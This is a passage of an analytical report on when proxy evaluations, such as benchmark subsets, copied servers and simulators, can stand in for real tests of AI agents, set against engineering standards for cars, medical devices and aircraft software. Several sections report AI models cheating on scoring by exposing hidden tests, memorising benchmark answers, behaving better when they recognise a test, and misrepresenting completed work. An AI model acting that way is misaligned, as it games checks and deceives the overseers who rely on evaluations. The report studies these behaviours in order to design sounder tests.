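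A new environment can have a similar effect even if the agent stays the same. If the company takes on customers with busy servers but short logs before making this repair, the agent will fail about 1% of their jobs on copies and 60% on live servers, so tests on copies will be falsely reassuring. Customers with long logs and little traffic would produce false alarms instead. The original 10,000 paired tests would not reveal either problem, because they included no such servers.

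A change to the system raises the same problem, as it did when the BeamNG and Donkey pair that worked for two driving systems did badly on a third. (The next section examines whether a proxy that worked for earlier models can be trusted for a new one.)

### Root-cause arguments in safety cases

Some safety cases rely on what Lee and colleagues call causal and explanatory arguments, in which a developer identifies the underlying cause of a failure, explains it and shows how it has been dealt with. Their review of 112 studies lists 13 that explicitly use such arguments. Only three of those are also listed as using mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour by analysing its internal workings.

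Developers can make a causal argument without understanding every step inside the agent. They can show that shorter logs stop a failure, just as the company can test the effect of traffic without inspecting a network's weights. But the tests have to change the suspected cause, and if the claim is about live servers, at least some of the tests must run on live servers.

These tests can be small when the proxy has helped find cases that often fail. Suppose the company believes a repair will stop the failures on busy live servers, where the agent fails 60% of jobs. If the repair did nothing, five randomly chosen jobs would all succeed only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Five successes would therefore be good evidence that the repair helps. To show that the remaining failure rate is low, the company would still need the larger number of trials from the first section.

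The safety case should also state which changes require a new check, as Lee and colleagues recommend. For the company's agent, one such change would be removing the filter that shortens live logs. Without the filter, the agent could lose track of its task on live servers too, and the earlier tests, which were run with the filter in place, would not have shown this.

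## Whether a proxy checked on earlier models holds for the next one

Replacing the model that runs an agent is a bigger change than removing a log filter, and a company may do it several times a year. The software company would like to carry over what its paired tests showed, for example that a job the agent passes on a copied server fails on the live server only 3.5% of the time. That works only if the new model resembles the earlier ones in whatever produced this relationship. But a new model is usually more capable, has more recent training data, and may be better at finding shortcuts or noticing a test. Any of these differences can change what a proxy result means, even if the proxy itself stays the same. (A later section covers the rules under which developers may treat a new model as similar to an older one.)

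### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

The effect of greater capability is easiest to measure with benchmarks, because researchers can check a predicted score against the full one. Running a large model on every question is expensive, so several methods predict the full score from a subset. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions to represent the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its average error was under 2%.

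These methods start with earlier models that have answered every question. They choose a subset of the questions and fit a formula that predicts a model's full score from its answers to the subset. The new model then answers only the subset.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt first split the models at random, using three-quarters to fit the formulas and the rest to test them. A simple average over 50 random questions was off by 4.8 percentage points. The best method, which fitted formulas to 10,000 random subsets and kept the most accurate one, reduced this to 2.7. A formula fitted to a single random subset was nearly as good (2.9), so the fitting mattered much more than the choice of questions.

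### When the new model is better than all earlier ones

A random split puts strong and weak models in both groups. Zhang and colleagues then imitated the release of a better model by fitting the formulas to the weakest half of the models and predicting the scores of the strongest 30%.

They also tested an estimator called AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), which works like the control variates described earlier. In place of simulations, it uses predictions of how the new model would do on each question, based on the earlier models' answers. If the new model answers n random questions out of N, the formula is:

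estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the sample)

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the experiment with a newer method, mRMR++, which picks questions that are informative about the full score but do not duplicate each other. They used 10% of the questions from seven benchmarks. The table gives errors in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report the average error and Bowyer and colleagues report the root mean square error, so rows can be compared only within the same study.

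| Study and method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues: formula that did best on similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues: AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Bowyer and colleagues: random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Bowyer and colleagues: mRMR++ | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Bowyer and colleagues: AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 |

In both studies, the method that was most accurate on similar models had about three times the error of a simple random sample on stronger ones. Adding questions barely helped, and with 200 of them the best formula from the first experiment was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the random sample.

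As a simplified example, suppose 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are so hard that no earlier model solved any of them. A formula fitted to those models' results will give these questions no weight, because they don't distinguish one earlier model from another. If a new model solves 95% of the other 600 questions and half of the hard ones, its true score is 77%, but the formula predicts about 57%. A random sample of 50 questions would include about 20 hard ones, and its score would match the true score on average. In an inability argument, the formula's underestimate would be falsely reassuring. Zhang and colleagues measured only the size of errors, not their direction, so formulas may not always underestimate scores on real benchmarks.

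Predictions were much more accurate for models from an unfamiliar developer than for stronger models. Bowyer and colleagues left out one family of models at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, and predicted its scores from the other families. The error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.9 points. Narrowing the gap in ability reduced the error only a little. When they fitted the formula to the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest half, the error on the strongest 30% was still 8.6 points. Errors might be smaller for a release that is only slightly better than its predecessor, but a developer of leading models can expect its new models to fall outside the range of earlier results fairly often.

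The methods that remain reliable save few questions. With 50 questions, AIPW's error on stronger models was 12.6% lower than that of a random sample, about the same improvement as adding 15 random questions. With 200 questions, it was only 2.3% lower. Asking 100 random questions instead of 50 reduced the error to 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. On similar models, Zhang and colleagues' own averages show an error of 3.3 points for 100 random questions and 2.7 for the best formula with 50, which contradicts their claim that doubling the random sample works better there too.

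Newer results for agents are similar. On DrafterBench, an agent benchmark, *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports an average error of 1.36% for plain random sampling and about 1.2% for its own method. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) instead predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. It uses disagreement between predictors, among other signals, to estimate how reliable each prediction is. Disagreement is a useful warning only if the predictors make different mistakes. In the example above, formulas fitted to the same earlier models would all leave out the hard questions and agree on the wrong score.

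### Problems the model has already seen

More recent training data can also mean that a score no longer reflects a model's ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark of 500 coding tasks, which it had helped create.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as one using a function name that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't specify, and another 5.1% had other problems.

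That makes 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit can't show how common such flaws are in the other 362 tasks, because it selected tasks that o3 often failed, and flawed tests make failure more likely. Even so, if 82 tasks are nearly unsolvable, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

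A model can still pass a flawed test if it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit shows that the models had seen some tasks, without showing how much this raised their scores. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

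The audit is compatible with METR's maintainer study, described earlier, in which the tests rarely rejected a valid change. A flawed test can also reject a change that is wrong anyway, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. As models improve, more of their remaining failures come from such tasks, so the share of failures that are really successes could become much higher than METR's 3.7%.

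Strict tests make a model look less capable, but a developer cannot rely on this to offset the boost from memorised answers, because different models have seen different tasks. A benchmark can be a fair test for models trained before its publication but partly test memory in later ones. The software company could cause this problem itself by training its next monitor on the old logs, because its 300 test commands come from those logs.

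### When a model exploits the scoring

A model may also pass a task it has never seen by tricking the program that scores it. If this is rare, the way evaluators count such passes hardly affects the results, and they may never have had to choose a rule. METR (2026) had to choose one when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June as its new flagship (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026).

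METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, given in hours of skilled human work. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

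| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's work is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats a trick that may work only in the test as skill, and leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators can't assume a low cheating rate in one setup will hold in another.

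METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it, and relying on a trend again assumes that the new model resembles earlier ones. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

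A developer can test whether this problem affects a safety claim by calculating the result under all three rules. If the claim holds only when cheating counts as failure, the evaluation does not support it.

### When a model recognises the test

A proxy for behaviour, as opposed to ability, works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for covert actions such as lying and sabotage in staged situations and tried to reduce them through training. Apollo Research says the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates the results.

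The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often (4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%). When the researchers added or removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed, so at least some of the improvement was probably due to the model recognising the test and might not carry over to real use.

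Awareness of the test rose much more, from 2% to 20.6%, during an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. This is only one run, with a model from 2025, and the measure can miss models that recognise a test without writing that down. Still, it shows that awareness can grow this much during ordinary training, without anyone trying to teach it.

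The size of this distortion depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose an agent would misbehave in 2% of test cases, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 20.6% of cases, the measured rate falls only to about 1.6%. But staged opportunities for misbehaviour are probably easier to recognise than routine work. If the 20.6% includes every case where it would have misbehaved, the measured rate falls to zero even though the agent's behaviour in real use is unchanged.

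METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but does not say how often. METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A developer who interpreted the new model's record the same way as the old one's would instead become less concerned.

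### Tests built from real conversations

One response is to test the new model on real conversations instead of staged ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way and compare the rates of misbehaviour with their predictions.

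Models mentioned tests in these simulated conversations about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. The method also detected changes better than the company's existing set of difficult prompts. In 13 comparable cases where the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

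However, for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. So the simplest form of the resemblance assumption worked quite well for this release. The simulation was most useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This happened in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of them, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

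The simulation's largest error was to underestimate "calculator hacking", in which a model calls the search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so old conversations were a smaller problem than imperfect copies of the tools.

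The simulation generates only one reply, so it is close to an offline test. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions in early experiments, but those predictions were about chat, and the data excluded OpenAI's business customers and its coding tool, Codex. Errors can build up more when an agent works on servers for hours. The simulation also can't rule out rare disasters, since by the rule of three even 100,000 clean replies are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.003%.

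#### Using public conversations

People outside the company can't see its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real rates for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

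That is good evidence that a proxy can remain useful across several generations of models. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. WildChat has few conversations of this sort, so the software company could learn little about its agent from such data and would do better to replay its own customers' sessions. Both studies come from OpenAI, and only OpenAI has the private data needed to check the real rates.

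### Checks before reusing a proxy

The most direct check is to run a small, fresh set of paired tests on the new model. The company could randomly choose 100 jobs that the new agent passed on copies and run them on live servers. If the old relationship still holds, about 3.5 should fail. If the company stopped relying on the copies when 8 or more failed, it would do so wrongly about 2% of the time and would detect a rise in the failure rate to 12% about 92% of the time. The jobs must be chosen at random, because methods for choosing especially informative cases rely on what was informative for earlier models.

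This check works for common failures, but like the random audits described earlier, it is far too small to support the company's claim of 1 in 10,000.

Held-out tasks are a check for memorisation. The company should write new tasks after collecting the new model's training data, keep them private and give them to both the old and new models. Suppose the old model scores 70% on both the old and the new tasks, while the new model scores 85% on the old tasks and 74% on the new ones. The old model's equal scores suggest that the two sets are similarly hard, so the new model's 11-point gap is a sign that it has seen some of the old tasks. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks for this reason, and cites one of its own benchmarks, which trained reviewers grade. Human grading costs more than automated scoring but makes tricks easier to notice.

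Finally, the safety case should state when the proxy evidence expires. The strictest condition is any retraining of the model, which is the limit Ma and Zhao set for their audits. A company that wants to keep the evidence for longer needs conditions that it can measure. For example, it could stop relying on the copied servers if any of the following happens:

- The new agent passes more jobs on the copies than any agent in the earlier paired tests.
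- Someone trains the agent or the monitor on data that include the test jobs.
- The verdict depends on whether detected cheating counts as a success or a failure.
- The agent's reasoning mentions a possible test more often than earlier agents' reasoning did.

The company can check for all of these warning signs before release without using a live server. Even if it finds none, it would still need the fresh paired tests. After release, it can compare its predictions with what happens in customers' sessions, as Williams and colleagues do, and set a limit on the error it will accept. If the error for one kind of failure were as large as the one for calculator hacking, the company would have to stop using the simulation for that kind of failure until it had found and fixed the cause.

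## What engineering standards require before simulation or analysis replaces tests

The software company wrote these conditions itself, and nobody outside it has to agree that they are strict enough. Makers of driverless cars, medical implants and aircraft software, however, must satisfy a regulator or an independent assessor. Their standards let simulation or mathematical analysis replace some tests, but require more than the developer's word. For simulations, they usually require a credibility assessment, which is a documented judgement that engineers can trust the model for one stated purpose.

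### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules are in two texts with essentially the same technical requirements, because countries belong to two different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

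Neither text became law everywhere at once. Members of the 1998 agreement decide how much of a global regulation to put into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. But a later notice from the United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, which fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

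UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global regulation on automated driving systems, requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, submit a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after release. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the automated driving system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules contain few fixed tests with pass marks. The session record attached to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring.

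#### What manufacturers must show about a simulator

Manufacturers have to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, which is the simulator plus the models and software that work with it. UNECE proposed adding this requirement to the global regulation two weeks before the vote. If a car maker had validated its simulated cameras only in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, for example, it could not rely on a simulated pass at 30 mm an hour, because that would fall outside the documented scope.

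According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, which describes the draft before its adoption, manufacturers must also estimate the simulator's numerical error, describe its assumptions and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of realism but required a simulation's quality to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and benefits if manufacturers believe that simulation is compulsory, but UNECE's summary supports his account on this point.

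These requirements build on earlier rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, divides a simulation's credibility into five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions under assessment. A simulator could do well on the first four and still fail the last, as when one that reproduces motorway driving almost perfectly is used to assess a delivery robot on a pavement.

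#### Whether a manufacturer can leave out a kind of test

Under the rules, simulation can replace particular physical tests but apparently not all track or road testing, since UNECE and UN News both list simulation, track tests and road tests as requirements. The manufacturer largely decides how to divide scenarios among the three. It can use simulation alone for a scenario such as a child running out from between parked cars, if the scenario is within the simulator's scope and the safety case justifies that choice.

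The manufacturer must also show that its tests together provide enough coverage. The European Commission's proposed guidance, as summarised by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers assess coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these is enough alone. For example, ten thousand simulated motorway scenarios would not make up for a lack of junction scenarios.

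An assessor then runs confirmatory tests. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE International, describes these tests as a way to verify that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate. The assessor could also request evidence on additional scenarios. UNECE's late amendment to the global regulation clarifies that the detailed track test provisions apply when confirmatory track testing "is conducted or required", which implies that some assessments will not include it. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, confirmatory tests can be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope.

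A virtual confirmatory test can reveal that a manufacturer misreported its results or chose easy scenarios. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, a matching result shows only that the simulator's output is repeatable. In the driving experiments described earlier, the verdict on a scenario often changed in another simulator or on a physical track. The assessor needs a physical test, or at least an independent simulator, to detect errors in the manufacturer's simulator.

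The guidance adds no obligations and is not final. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The forum is also discussing a more direct substitution that would let manufacturers choose virtual tests instead of the physical ones that other UN vehicle regulations prescribe. The UK and the European Commission based their proposal on Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the subject left several issues open, including levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty, the size of safety margins and the qualifications authorities need. So the regulators who wrote the credibility requirements have not settled how good a simulator must be to replace a specific test.

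### Matching validation to risk in medical devices

Makers of medical devices often submit simulation results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In November 2023, the agency issued guidance on how to show that such results are credible. The guidance builds on V&V 40, a 2018 verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the model represents the real world accurately and, unlike verification, requires real-world data.

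The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on the guidance, describes nine steps and illustrates the early ones with a metal implant that might crack from repeated loading. Suppose the implant is a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. The risk ratings and numbers below are illustrative.

1. **State the question of interest.** The company asks whether the stent resists fatigue fracture under the worst squeezing it is likely to face. "Is the stent safe?" would be too broad.
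2. **State the context of use.** This is the model's role in answering the question. The company will combine simulations with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor, the stress the metal can withstand divided by the highest stress it will face.
3. **Assess the model risk.** This depends on model influence (how much the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (the harm that a wrong answer could cause, considering both its severity and its probability). A fracture could kill a patient, so the consequence is high. The physical tests limit the model's influence, and the company rates the overall risk as medium.
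4. **Choose the kinds of evidence.** The company will check the code for errors, estimate the numerical error and compare the model's predictions with bench tests, in which a machine squeezes real stents.
5. **Set the level of rigour for each factor.** One factor is the number of stents in the bench tests. The levels are a single stent, several stents or a statistically relevant number. Medium risk justifies the middle level.
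6. **Argue that the plan is adequate.** The company explains why this evidence would be enough, and can ask the FDA for feedback before starting.
7. **Carry out the plan.**
8. **Judge whether the results are adequate.** If the company missed one of its goals, it has to explain why the evidence is still sufficient.
9. **Report on the model's credibility.** The company submits this report separately from the simulation results.

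If the company skipped the physical fatigue tests, a fracture would be just as harmful, but the simulation would be the only evidence about fatigue. The simulation's influence and the model risk would therefore both rise to high, and the company would have to validate the model on a statistically relevant number of stents. Replacing a test with a proxy thus requires stronger evidence than using the proxy alongside the test, even though the model and the device are the same.

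The number of stents tested matters because stents vary. If their measured deformation has a standard deviation of 10%, the average of three stents has a standard error of 5.8%, and the average of 30 has one of 1.8%. With only three stents, the company would probably miss a 10% error in its model.

The accuracy a model needs also depends on how close its prediction is to the limit. Suppose validation shows that real stresses could be up to 20% higher than predicted. A stent with a predicted safety factor of 1.5 would still have a factor of 1.25 at worst, which leaves a margin. If the predicted factor were 1.1, the real one could be as low as 0.92 and the stent could crack, so the same model would not be accurate enough. The FDA therefore suggests comparing predictions with safety thresholds when judging the evidence.

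#### When nobody can measure the outcome in patients

V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will validate a model with well-controlled bench tests. The FDA's guidance also covers other kinds of evidence, such as data from animals or patients. This flexibility is useful because some outcomes are very hard to measure directly. For instance, an implant can heat up during an MRI scan, but it would be difficult to validate a model of that heating with clinical data. Engineers can compare the model with a bench experiment instead, but that experiment is also a proxy for the patient.

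Fitting a model to existing data by adjusting its parameters can support its credibility, but validation requires data that played no part in building the model. A company can also compare a group of virtual patients with statistics from a real population without checking any virtual patient individually. Errors in opposite directions could then cancel out, as they did for the small car, which had similar numbers of simulated and physical failures but in different tests.

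#### Why the guidance leaves out machine learning

The guidance covers models based on first principles, such as the laws of physics or known biological mechanisms, and excludes stand-alone machine-learning and statistical models. If a model combines the two, the guidance covers only the first-principles part. An AI developer therefore cannot cite the guidance as approval for replacing tests of a language model with benchmark scores.

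The steps could still be useful. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that applied a similar process to AI models used in decisions about drugs. The software company could do the same for its copied servers, with the question being whether the agent destroys data in at most 1 in 10,000 sessions. If the company ran no full sessions on live servers, the copies would have high influence, and losing a customer's data is a serious consequence. The company would therefore need the most rigorous level of validation, which means many paired tests on copies and live servers.

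The equations in a stent model give the stent maker a reason to expect the model to work at loads slightly beyond those tested on the bench. The company would have no comparable reason to expect an agent that passes on a copied server to pass on a live one, so it would depend more heavily on paired tests that resemble actual use.

### Unknown hazards in UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case that addresses a list of topics. It does not require a minimum mileage or a fixed set of tests. A developer can use simulation instead of some road tests if the safety case justifies this and an independent assessor accepts the argument. The safety case must also justify relying on the simulator, since a faulty one could make a dangerous vehicle look safe.

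Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, proposed with Michael Wagner in 2018 that each more realistic stage of testing should focus on what the previous stage left out. A developer might first test route planning in a simulation where the car detects every object perfectly. The next simulation would add detection errors, and track tests would then check whether real sensors make the kinds of errors included in the simulation. Physical tests used this way must be able to prove the simulator's assumptions wrong, but they don't have to repeat every simulated scenario, which makes more efficient use of a few expensive runs.

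This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as a camera mistaking a white lorry for the sky. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Siemens describes the goal as discovering unknown unsafe scenarios and making them known and safe.

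Simulation is well suited to known hazards. If a low sun confuses a car's camera, a developer can simulate hundreds of sun angles and road surfaces. Simulation can also reveal unexpected combinations of familiar elements. But a simulator with 10 kinds of weather, 20 road layouts and 50 pedestrian behaviours can produce 10,000 combinations, none of which will include a mattress falling from a van unless somebody has added one. Developers therefore also need to look for hazards outside the simulator, using sources such as road driving and accident records.

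ISO 21448 also requires an argument that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Developers can support this argument with a target, such as a number of hours on representative roads without a hazardous event. The rule of three applies to this target too, so simulation saves the least road testing for unknown hazards.

#### Warning signs after release

UL 4600 expects developers to keep checking the safety case after release, using safety performance indicators that measure whether the case's claims and assumptions still hold. These indicators include crashes and earlier warning signs, such as driving too close to the car ahead.

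The European Commission tested such warning signs on driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a random crash looks more dangerous by that warning sign than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

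The indicators detected dangerous situations well, but they are surrogates, and the study contains no trial-level evidence that improving them reduces crashes.

### Proof in place of tests in aviation software

Even a simple program can have too many inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once.

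Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, which proves mathematically that a precisely described program or model has a certain property. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, with proofs for software on the A380.

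DO-333 attaches several conditions:

- The developer must describe the software and its requirements in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption, for example about the range of inputs or the computer that will run the program.
- If the proof concerns the source code, the developer must show that the proven property still holds after the source has been translated into machine code.
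- The developer must check that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unexplained code. With tests, developers look for such gaps partly by measuring which parts of the code the tests run.

A sound method may raise false alarms, but as long as its assumptions hold, it cannot give false reassurance about the property it checks. Empirical proxies can't offer this guarantee. Developers still have to run tests on the actual aircraft computer, because the hardware may not behave as the proof assumes.

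Formal analysis also cannot show that a requirement is correct. Suppose a function limits how far a wing flap can move, and the requirement sets the limit at 30° when it should be 20°. A flawless proof would confirm only that the flap never moves beyond 30°.

This is why DO-333 is of limited use to the software company. The company cannot write a mathematical definition of "data that nobody asked the agent to touch", so it cannot prove that its monitor blocks every harmful command. It could replace the monitor with a simple filter that accepts only a fixed list of commands and prove that none of them deletes a file. That proof could replace many tests of the filter. But the agent might still do harm with permitted commands, for example by filling a disk until a database stops saving new orders, and the company would have to test for that.

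### How the standards compare

| Standard | Can a proxy replace a test? | Must developers validate it against real tests? | Does the burden rise with the stakes? | Must they show why the results agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | Yes for particular tests, but not for a whole kind of testing | Yes, within a documented scope | Yes | No, but they must explain discrepancies |
| FDA guidance and V&V 40 | Yes, case by case | Usually, with bench, animal or patient data | Yes, through model risk | Not directly, but the model must rest on first principles |
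| UL 4600 | Yes, if the safety case justifies it | The safety case must justify the simulator | Yes, through risk assessment | No |
| ISO 21448 | Partly, mainly for known hazards | They must justify the simulation's validity | Yes, through the acceptable level of risk | No, but they must analyse what triggers hazards |
| DO-333 | Yes, except for tests on the target computer | No, but the method must be sound and its assumptions justified | Yes, through software levels | Yes, the proof provides the reason |

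The standards' clearest point of agreement is that higher stakes should require more evidence. In DO-178C, software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26. V&V 40 also bases the requirement on how much the decision relies on the proxy, so a developer can reduce the evidence needed by keeping some of the physical tests. An AI developer could use the same approach to decide how many paired tests a proxy needs.

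Only DO-333 allows substitution without comparing the proxy with real results, and it requires a proof instead. AI developers sometimes have neither a comparison nor a proof, as with the proxy tasks for cyberattacks described earlier.

#### Agreement for the wrong reason

None of the standards that rely on simulation explicitly requires developers to show that simulated and real failures have the same cause. The closest requirements apply after a problem occurs. Under guidance that SAE proposed for the UN rules, a manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision involving the automated system in its road tests or in confirmatory tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show how it has addressed the causes before approval. Manufacturers must also explain discrepancies between simulation and reality.

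Neither duty applies when the simulated and real cars both pass, or when both leave the lane at the same bend for different reasons. In the second case, if an engineer fixed only the cause of the simulated car's failure, the requirement to explain discrepancies would not apply until someone ran more physical tests.

Whenever a developer claims that a repair fixed a real failure, it should test the repair in the real setting. This rule seems more practical than requiring a causal explanation for every match between a simulator and a track. The broader rule would be hard to follow because the two may agree on thousands of uneventful runs, and explaining each one teaches little.

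Japan has warned that end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, make it difficult to reproduce failures and find their root causes. It proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for such systems, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

### Can a developer satisfy these procedures on paper?

A model can be bad even if its credibility assessment is fully documented. The FDA's guidance is deliberately general. It lets manufacturers define their own credibility factors and levels of rigour, and it does not specify how much credibility any type of submission needs. A manufacturer could define its highest level of rigour as five test samples, meet that level and report that it achieved its goal.

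The UN rules leave similar room for judgment. London acknowledges that the quality of a simulation is "inherently difficult" to quantify and that the field has lacked a common vocabulary for it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UK paper found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack specific provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. Proposed guidance on testing how a vehicle responds to failures referred to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. The European Commission's revision removed that reference and instead encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios.

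In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they missed serious fire hazards that a careful analysis would have found. The safety case did not assess a simulator, but a company could make the same mistake with a simulator it has used for years and no longer questions.

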